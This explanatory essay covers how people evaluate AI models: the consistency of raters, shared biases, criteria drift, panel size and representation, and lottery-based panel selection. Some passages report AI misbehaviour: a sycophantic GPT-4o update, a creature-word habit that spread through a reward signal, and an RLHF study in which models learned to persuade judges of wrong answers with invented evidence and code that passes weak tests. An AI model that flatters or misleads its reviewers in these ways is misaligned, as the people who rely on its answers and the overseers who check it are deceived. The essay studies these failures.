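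OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the delay after the first count in November let the habit spread to another model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction not to mention them.

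Staff could trace the goblins because they could count a word and compare the counts across personalities, training tasks and model versions. Testers who say that a model feels slightly off would have to describe that feeling as a behaviour, such as praising a weak business idea, before anyone could measure how often it occurs and which reward signals favour it.

### How often do people agree with themselves?

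In both cases the people who noticed a fault were right. But the same person may judge the same case differently on another day, which makes human judgement an unsteady standard. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this for moral choices by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeating the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

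Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, described by facts such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers changed the order of the patients and the facts to make these pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but based their results on those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. They measured stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice on a repeated pair. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable.

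People hardly ever changed their answers on easy cases, where more than 99% of all choices went to the same patient. In the larger study, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on these cases, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three cases that divided participants. In the smaller study, only one case was truly divisive, and average stability there was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial cases at around 10 to 18%, although the averages for these four cases lie between 10 and 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six repeated cases.

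Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, participants confirmed each choice in a separate window and went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one case compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. The researchers used each person's other choices to estimate the priority they would give each patient. People's answers were less stable when the two priorities were close (correlation 0.43 on the controversial cases). Some people may have been indifferent between the patients and picked one or the other without changing their views.

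This instability limits how well any value model can do. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, and each occasion is independent of the others. A perfect model of that person always predicts the usual answer, so it is right 86% of the time. The person's own answers on two occasions match only if both are the usual answer or both are the unusual one:

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

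A perfect model therefore agrees with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves. If raters repeat their answers 76% of the time, a model can still match them more often than that. The gap is smaller if some people are more consistent than others. If half of them always give the same answer and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time, the ceiling is still 86%, but people match themselves about 80% of the time.

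In a test that asked each question once, the 14% of answers that don't match the perfect model would look like errors. Repeating the questions helps to separate these from real errors. If the person answers three times and the reviewer takes the majority, the result is the person's usual answer with a probability of 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14, or about 95%. This removes most of the false errors, while the model's real errors will usually still show up. In practice the answers are not fully independent, because people may remember their earlier ones.

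Leaving out the hard cases would make a test more reliable but less informative. In easy cases, nearly everyone gives the kidney to the patient who is better off on most counts, so many different sets of values fit those cases equally well. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the difficult choices reveal most about where a person switches from choosing one patient to choosing the other, and people repeat these choices least consistently.

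The researchers also trained a separate model on each session of each participant and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73 to 75%. Even a perfectly consistent person would not reach 100%, because models trained on an artificial participant who followed fixed rules agreed on only 88 to 89%. Still, one person's views on two days were not much closer than the views of two different people. The study had few participants, who were mostly American and had nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent.

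A small later test suggests that people may be less consistent about chatbot answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was only slight, they did so in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). These are rates of self-agreement, so the comparable figure in the example above is 76%, not 86%. Some of the changes may not have been reversals, because people could also choose "about the same". The researchers responded by testing reward models only on pairs for which people had a strong preference.

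### Biases that reviewers share with raters

Averaging many judgements reduces the effect of random changes of mind, but it does not remove a tendency that reviewers share with the raters who trained the reward model. A shared preference for flattery probably helped the GPT-4o update do better in its user trial.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could produce a shared tendency. Raters often work for contractors, and some may spend long periods reading about violence, abuse or self-harm. Under such strain, the hypothesis goes, they may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Their choices would then partly reflect their own state during the work. The effect on the data is simple to calculate:

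observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the probability that raters prefer the comforting answer in normal conditions, f is the share of judgements they make under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that probability. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, raters prefer the comforting answer 53% of the time. Collecting ten times as many judgements under the same conditions would not change this figure.

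Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 53% preference for the comforting answer gives it a score 0.12 higher than the other answer's. Training can amplify this small difference. If it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(10 × reward), two answers that started out equally likely end up at about 77% and 23%.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Colleagues with the same schedule and the same material tend to give related answers, so each additional colleague adds less information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics:

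effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With N = 1,000 raters in groups of n = 200 and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between members of a group, the effective number of raters is only about 48. The correlation does not increase the bias, but it makes estimates of the bias less certain. High agreement among such raters would not be reassuring either, because it could come from shared strain.

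The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that raters of chatbot answers underwent such a change, or that one affected any particular model. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate online content or label harmful material, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. Researchers could check the hypothesis's prediction that the excess of comforting language appears in answers about distress, loneliness and loss but not in answers to neutral questions. The hypothesis also predicts that raters favour unconditional approval more strongly the longer they have been exposed to distressing content, but only companies with records of individual raters could test that.

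### Standards that change during a review

Reviewers may also change what they are looking for as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift". In their experiment, nine practitioners who had built products with language models graded the outputs of a GPT-3.5 system meant to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet. A tool then used their grades to choose automatic tests for the rest of the outputs.

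Five of the nine participants changed their standards while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the system behaved, they accepted outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of them also gave bad grades to outputs they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

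Adding a criterion usually improves a review. Relaxing one is harder to assess, because the original rule may have been too strict or the reviewer may have become used to a fault. After either kind of change, early and late grades measure different things, so reviewers need to apply the revised criteria to what they have already graded. The study was small and allowed at most 40 minutes for the task, so it cannot show how common the problem is or whether standards would have settled with more time.

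A far larger study has since found that standards also change over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The researchers used only votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout.

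For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The ranking of the models did not change in the same way. In 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

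Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality qₐ and q_b and has a threshold r, the lowest quality that he or she finds acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" if the better answer falls below the threshold:

max(qₐ, q_b) < r

Suppose the two answers have qualities of 6 and 4. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks the first. If better chatbots elsewhere raise the voter's threshold to 7, both answers count as bad, although the first is still better.

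New and more critical visitors explain only part of the change. Within individual returning voters' records, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The trend also held when the researchers allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. However, the data identify voters by network address, which several people may share. The data also omit the text of the questions, so the researchers could not check whether visitors had asked harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels did not capture.

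A falling approval rate therefore does not by itself show that a model has become worse. Developers can get a point of comparison by repeating some old material in each round of reviews. If approval of a new version and of an unchanged reference model both fall by 8 points, the reviewers have probably become stricter. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

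Experts' ratings also vary over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before the team could be confident that the change was more than noise. The researchers gave qualities such as originality and clarity much the same relative importance both times.

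The team had used the first ratings to tune a system that selects ideas written by a language model. The apparent improvement in the second round disappeared when they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. That correction is imprecise because it depends on one idea per person, and the average change of 0.44 points was not statistically significant. The result still shows that a developer needs repeated items to tell whether the system has improved or the raters have become more generous.

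### Wrong answers that persuade

Reviewers who apply their standards consistently can still approve a wrong answer if it is convincing enough. A policy could learn to write such answers if its reward model was trained on the judgments of people who can be persuaded by them. The best-known experiment on this question is from 2024, and later work has cast doubt on part of it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained one reading model with a reward based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming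 model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the tests that human reviewers tended to write.

Then 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after reinforcement learning. Correctness had barely improved, but approval had risen in all three settings. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers.

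| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers put in as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs written after training. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics looked more authoritative. The programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied on running their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

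*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, 2026) re-examined the original paper's training code. The code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the passage. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. This left persuasive writing as the main way to earn a higher reward. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

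Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general chatbot preferences, but restored the passages and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the missing text and also on the older model or other details of the set-up.

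The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Its findings weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. But the reviewers in 2024 accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more polished, and the flaws in the training code do not change that. A policy may face similar conditions whenever a task is too hard for both it and the reward model, because improving its argument is then easier than improving its answer.

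The time limit also contributed to errors. Reviewers had three minutes, and few people can read the passages that quickly, since they averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Even before training, the reviewers misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages with no time limit.

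## How many people must a panel have before minority views appear in it?

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI evaluations commonly use groups of three to five people, like those that supplied the correct answers in the reading experiment. A few careful readers can usually settle what a passage says. But when people disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, a panel can report only its own members' views, however carefully they work.

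### The arithmetic of a random panel

Suppose a company draws its panel at random from a large population, and a group makes up a share p of that population. Each panel member has a probability of 1 − p of coming from outside the group, so the chance that a panel of n people includes nobody from it is:

chance of absence = (1 − p)^n

A panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population. A panel would need 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one member of that group. For a group that makes up a fraction p of the population, the panel size needed for a 95% chance is about 3/p.

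If a population consists of 20 groups of 5% each, even a panel of 59 people will probably not include someone from every group. Each group has about a 5% chance of being absent, so on average about one of the 20 will be missing.

Having someone from a group on the panel is also very different from knowing what the group thinks. If a share q of people approve of an answer, a random sample of n people will usually (95% of the time) give a figure within this distance of q:

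margin of error = 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

With 12 people and an evenly split population, the margin of error is 28 percentage points, so six approvals out of 12 are compatible with any true approval rate from 22% to 78%. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 people, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 385.

The same limits apply inside each group. A random panel of 59 has, on average, three members from a 5% group. Even if all three reject an answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the group that would reject it runs from 29% to 100%. The table shows how quickly the numbers needed grow if a company wants a 10-point margin of error for the group itself.

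| Group's share of the population | Chance that a panel of 12 has no member from it | Panel size for a 95% chance of at least one member | Panel size for 96 members on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 14 | 480 |
| 10% | 28% | 29 | 960 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 | 1,920 |
| 1% | 89% | 299 | 9,600 |

A company can avoid panels of thousands by recruiting 96 people directly from the minority group, but it must first decide which groups matter.

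Adding people to a panel doesn't help a minority if the company keeps only the majority verdict. Suppose 30% of the population would reject an answer and everyone else would accept it. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will reject it 16% of the time, but a majority of 15 will reject it only 5% of the time, because a larger panel reflects the population's majority view more reliably.

### How many ratings does each item need?

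A developer that records which group each rater belongs to can estimate a separate answer for each group. Real dissent is hard to tell from carelessness, though, because both depart from the consensus. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical method for separating them. The method assumes that on each item a rater either gives their group's answer or answers carelessly, and that some raters are careless more often than others. It then looks for the group answers and rates of carelessness that best explain all the ratings. A lone dissenting rating counts for more if it comes from someone who usually agrees with the rest of their group.

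Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters whose true opinions they knew. The raters were split 80 to 20 between a majority and a minority, and there were 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five ratings. Standard methods, which infer one correct label per item, stayed accurate for the majority but became less accurate for the minority as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of the raters' reliability also correlated better with the true values, at 0.81 compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method that assumes a single correct label. A developer who relied on a method like MACE might dismiss competent raters only because they belonged to a group that disagreed.

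In a second simulation, the researchers changed the size of the minority. With a 30% minority, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy about the minority's opinions. With a 10% minority, the same accuracy would require more than 15 ratings. The formula for absence gives nearly the same answer. Five random raters include nobody from a 30% minority on 17% of items, and reaching the same rate for a 10% minority takes 17 raters.

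The 92% is less impressive given that a method that always assigned the majority's answer to the minority would have been right about 80% of the time, since the groups disagreed on only 20% of the items in this simulation. The simulation also gave every member of a group the same opinion on each item. Members of real groups disagree with each other, so estimating a real group's views takes more ratings than the simulation needed.

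Pandita and colleagues asked how many ratings developers need to tell a better model from a worse one. They used 350 chatbot conversations from the DICES dataset, in which the same 123 people had rated every conversation for safety. They simulated one model that matched the human raters and another with 30% of its ratings changed at random. When they compared the models on the most common rating for each conversation, they needed about 5,000 ratings, with 40 people per conversation. Comparing the full spread of ratings took only 1,000 ratings, but worked best with 100 people per conversation. Similarly, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had reported that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than the same budget spread over more items.

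However, a thousand ratings cover only ten conversations if each one gets 100. That may be enough to compare two models, but reviewers looking for unknown errors need many more conversations. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the material. On a large collection of social media comments, Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per comment was often enough for tests based on the most common label.

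### Thirty groups and a thousand images

To ensure that small groups were represented, Google DeepMind researchers recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 demographic groups. The groups were every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities, such as Latino men aged 44 or over. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, DIVE, which contains the panel's safety ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts.

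With 24 people, the margin of error for a group is still 20 points. Each person also rated only about 50 images, so a typical image received about one rating from each of the 30 groups. DIVE can therefore show how groups differ across many images, but not what young Black women, for example, think of one image.

Rastogi and colleagues asked raters to score how harmful they personally found each image, from 0 to 4. The average score was 1.08 among women and 0.85 among men, and 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among White raters. They also calculated how likely a member of one group was to give a higher score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women over men, 0.57 for Black over White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest age group over the oldest. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the first two figures fell to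 0.52 and 0.53. Reviewers who ask people to guess others' reactions will therefore see less of the disagreement between groups.

These average differences are small, but they can change the verdict on particular images. To simulate two small panels reviewing the same image, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel would probably have passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters disagreed.

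Grouping raters by more than one trait revealed some differences that single traits hid. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a score above 1 means that members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. The youngest raters scored 1.04 overall, but young Black raters scored 1.39. Among combinations of two traits, only the results for the two younger groups of Black raters remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and none of the results for combinations of age and gender did.

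Thirty groups still leave out a lot. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. The design had no places for non-binary people, and it counted Middle Eastern raters as East Asian. Recruitment did not take religion, politics or disability into account.

Each added trait multiplies the number of groups. DIVE paid each participant $22.50, so 24 people in each of 30 groups would cost $16,200. Adding three levels of education and four political categories would create 360 groups, and filling them would take 8,640 people and cost $194,400. A developer would first want to know whether these traits predict what people value.

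### Do demographic traits stand for values?

Earlier studies had mixed findings on how much raters' demographic traits explain their disagreements. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites one study that linked disagreements to age, gender, race and education, and another that analysed eight datasets and found that such traits explained only a limited part of the variation.

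Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographic traits with written descriptions of a person's values. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, which might mention a strong belief in individual liberty. A second language model then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile, from demographic traits, from examples of earlier ratings, or from no personal information at all. The researchers measured how much each description helped:

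usable information = average of [log P(actual rating, given the description) − log P(actual rating, given no description)]

If a description raises the probability of the actual rating from 50% to 60%, for example, it provides log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits.

Examples of earlier ratings helped most, and the profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those examples in the four largest datasets. Demographic traits generally added little, except in OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. Political affiliation is itself close to a statement of values, so this exception gives little support for using age or gender as a substitute for values.

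On the DICES safety ratings, sorting people into two profile clusters kept 60% of the usable information and predicted their ratings better than country did. The clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxic language. When Sorensen and colleagues made four clusters, each cluster drew almost evenly from all the demographic groups.

The comparison gives the profiles an advantage, though, because they are inferred from the same person's ratings on the same kind of task. A description such as "high tolerance for offensive language" may reflect a rating habit as much as a value, and nobody asked the raters whether it described them. Recruiters also know a person's age before the work starts, but can infer a profile only after the person has rated something.

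### Do safety judgements differ between cultures?

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined whether people from different parts of the world judge safety differently even when they share the same demographic traits. They assigned raters in eight datasets to cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map. This map places countries along two dimensions drawn from the World Values Survey: traditional or secular values, and an emphasis on survival or on self-expression. They then fitted a model of this form:

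rating = baseline + demographic traits + cultural zone + rater effect + item effect + error

The rater effect measures how strict a rater generally is, and the item effect measures how harmful the item seems to raters overall. Adding cultural zones to demographic traits significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. DIVE was one of the two exceptions, which is unsurprising because its panel came from two countries. In the other, 97% of the raters came from one zone.

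On average, cultural zones reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.6%. Adding demographic traits to a model with neither traits nor zones reduced it by about 5%. The largest reduction from cultural zones, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which people from each culture rated a different set of images, so differences between the images may explain some of it.

A 5% reduction barely helps predict one person's strictness, but it can matter for a group. If membership in one of two equally large groups accounts for 5% of the variation in strictness, a random member of the stricter group is stricter than a random member of the other about 63% of the time.

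Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that only one culture would consider unsafe. They divided the map into four quadrants and estimated the probability H that most people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. An item's score for a quadrant is:

score = H for that quadrant × (1 − H) for each of the others

One item was a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant considered it harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did. These ratings give an H of about 0.2% for the first quadrant and 98% for the second, so the second quadrant's score is also about 98%.

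In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items had a score above 50% for exactly one quadrant. A panel without raters from that quadrant would probably have passed them. Some of these scores may be due to chance, because the method accepts as few as three ratings per quadrant. Suppose two groups have identical views and every member has a 50% chance of calling an item unsafe. With three ratings from each group, chance alone would push one group's score above 50% for 22% of such items, but above 70% for only 3%. Most real items are less evenly divided or have more ratings. Still, the safer estimate is the share of about 3% that Saakyan and colleagues found with a threshold of 70%.

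### Why do the findings differ?

A study of everyday advice seems to contradict all this. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on dilemmas such as whether a frightened manager should admit that fear to the team. Ten people judged each of 2,262 dilemmas. They calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that showed a given trait, such as empathy. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time, while women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest gap in empathy was between age groups, at 47% for ages 18 to 34 and 41% for ages 45 to 54.

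The task may explain part of the contrast, since people may share more assumptions about how to treat colleagues than about what is offensive to say about a religion. The sample was also narrow, with most raters coming from the United States and the United Kingdom.

The averages could also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another choose the empathetic action in half of the dilemmas, and the figures are reversed in the other half. Both groups then average 50%, although they disagree about every dilemma. Ten raters per dilemma are too few to check for this in individual dilemmas. The stable averages therefore show that no group was much more empathetic overall, but not that the groups would give the same advice.

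Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, provide evidence that the content of an item matters in this way. They modelled ratings of harmful language using rater traits, text features and combinations of the two. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect of its own, but in one of them, hateful words influenced ratings more strongly the older the rater was. A panel that reviewed only texts without such words could have missed this difference.

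Earlier researchers had found demographic differences in that dataset. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because their model also accounted for each rater's general strictness. The dataset has about 13,000 ratings from 262 people, or about 50 each. If an analysis treats all 50 as independent, one unusually strict woman counts as 50 pieces of evidence that women are strict.

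Saakyan and colleagues made the same allowance and still found that demographic traits mattered in six of their eight datasets. But they tested whether all the traits together improved predictions, whereas Maurer and colleagues looked for individual effects among as many as 5,264 candidates, using a method that pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero. An effect too weak to detect individually could still improve predictions when combined with others. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets, so a developer cannot safely assume that the traits that divided raters in one task will divide them in the next.

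A small pilot on the actual task would help with that choice. The developer could record demographic traits and a few relevant attitudes, such as tolerance for swearing, and see which separate people's judgements on particular items. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, demographic traits and value profiles together usually predicted ratings better than either alone.

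## How should panel members be chosen and their verdicts combined?

A pilot study can show a developer which traits and attitudes divide people on a task. The developer must then find reviewers who differ in those ways and combine their judgements into one verdict. Both steps involve decisions about whose views count, and either can change the result.

How to choose a panel and combine its verdicts depends on what the panel is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, which apply equally well to reviewers: extending the developer's own judgement, providing evidence, and having the authority to decide. A company that wants its own rules applied to more cases needs people who understand those rules. If it wants evidence of what the public prefers, it needs a cross-section of the public. If the panel has authority, its members need some claim to decide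 on other people's behalf, which a random draw might give them. Common ways of validating raters' answers are inappropriate when those answers are votes or reports of their own preferences.

### Recruiting by sign-up, by quota and by values

The cheapest method is to accept whoever signs up for the work. All the comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless answers came from only 115 people, who made well over a thousand each. The dataset doesn't record who made which comparison, so nobody can check whether some groups chose differently from others.

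Quotas on an online recruitment platform give the developer more control. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. They aimed for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity, political views and country, but still ended up with too few conservatives, older adults and people from gender minorities. Quotas also balance only the traits they cover, so a 70-year-old who does surveys online may still be unlike most other people of that age.

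A developer can instead choose people because their values differ. It might ask applicants about religion, authority and personal freedom, then reserve seats for people with contrasting answers. A reserved seat guarantees that someone on the panel holds a rare view, which a small random panel can easily miss. This method is better for finding objections than for measuring how many people share them, because the panel's approval rate doesn't show how common an opinion is. Whoever writes the questionnaire also decides which values matter.

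### Drawing lots under quotas

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected residents who discuss a question of public policy. According to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), organisers usually invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who accept, typically 2 to 5%. Some groups, such as college graduates, accept more readily than others. Organisers correct for this with quotas, which might require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women.

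Quotas conflict with the ideal of giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates. Any lottery that meets these quotas gives graduates an average chance of 5/80, or about 6%, and non-graduates an average chance of 5/20, or 25%.

When quotas cover several traits, the method of drawing members also affects each volunteer's chance of serving. Suppose there are six volunteers: three female graduates, one male graduate, one woman without a degree and one man without a degree. A panel of two must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. It must therefore pair either a female graduate with the man without a degree, or the male graduate with the woman without a degree. If the method picks the second pair only 5% of the time, both of its members have a 5% chance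 of serving. If it picks that pair 25% of the time and otherwise chooses equally among the three female graduates, everyone has at least a 25% chance. That is the highest possible minimum, although the man without a degree still has a 75% chance.

An older algorithm, which Flanigan and colleagues call LEGACY, filled a panel one person at a time and avoided people who seemed likely to cause a quota problem later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on.

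A real pool of volunteers allows far too many panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and recalculates. When no other panel would help, it draws the final panel from the lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared the algorithms on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The least likely volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. The people LEGACY almost never picked tended to have several traits that were too common in the pool. Organisers can also make LEXIMIN's lottery easy to check. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted it into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. A volunteer who was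 on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%.

The lottery is fair only among people who volunteer. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on a blog about random selection in politics, says that organisers use quotas to "supposedly compensate" for an unrepresentative pool. Quotas can correct the number of non-graduates, but not for differences between those who accept an invitation and the great majority who don't. If people who distrust technology companies decline to review a chatbot, the panel will lack their views even when it meets every quota.

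### Recruiting for Community Alignment

Researchers at Meta used the method of Flanigan and colleagues to repair a recruitment effort that had missed its targets. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons of chatbot answers made by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team asked a data-labelling company to recruit raters whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity and education matched that of people who use generative AI in each country.

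The raters who completed the work differed considerably from these targets. In India, 69% were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. Education was the hardest trait to balance, because people who do online piecework tend to be well educated and the project required some English. Even raters in Brazil who judged answers in Portuguese had to read the instructions in English and explain their choices in English so that staff could check the quality.

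Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then used an algorithm to select a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on balancing education. In India, the share of men fell from 69% to 54%, but in the United States, the share of people with at least some graduate-level education only fell from 42% to 41%. They recorded political views but did not use them for matching, and in the balanced Italian subset 24% of people leaned left and 10% leaned right. They warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

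The same team came closer to its targets with a simpler task. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, and these samples also matched the population on education and region. Each person chose between ready-made answers to 20 prompts, whereas a typical Community Alignment rater completed 26 conversations. Shorter tasks may make it easier to recruit and keep a broad panel, though the two projects also differed in other ways.

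Even a balanced panel can only choose between the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model writes only secular answers, the panel's choices can't reveal this difference. When the researchers had 21 language models write sets of four answers to everyday prompts in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

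### Three rules and three verdicts

Suppose 100 people review a model. They belong to groups of 60, 30 and 10, whose approval rates are 90%, 80% and 20%. The pooled approval rate is 80%, since 54 + 24 + 2 = 80 people approve. The mean of the three group rates is 63%, and the lowest is 20%. If the company requires 70% approval, the model passes on the pooled rate but fails on the mean and the lowest rate. If it requires 50%, the model fails only on the lowest rate.

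The table shows how the three figures respond to changes in the panel.

| Panel | Pooled approval | Mean of group rates | Lowest group rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80% | 63% | 20% |
| Everyone in the smallest group rejects the model | 78% | 57% | 0% |
| The developer splits the largest group into two groups of 30 | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| The developer recruits equal numbers from each group | 63% | 63% | 20% |

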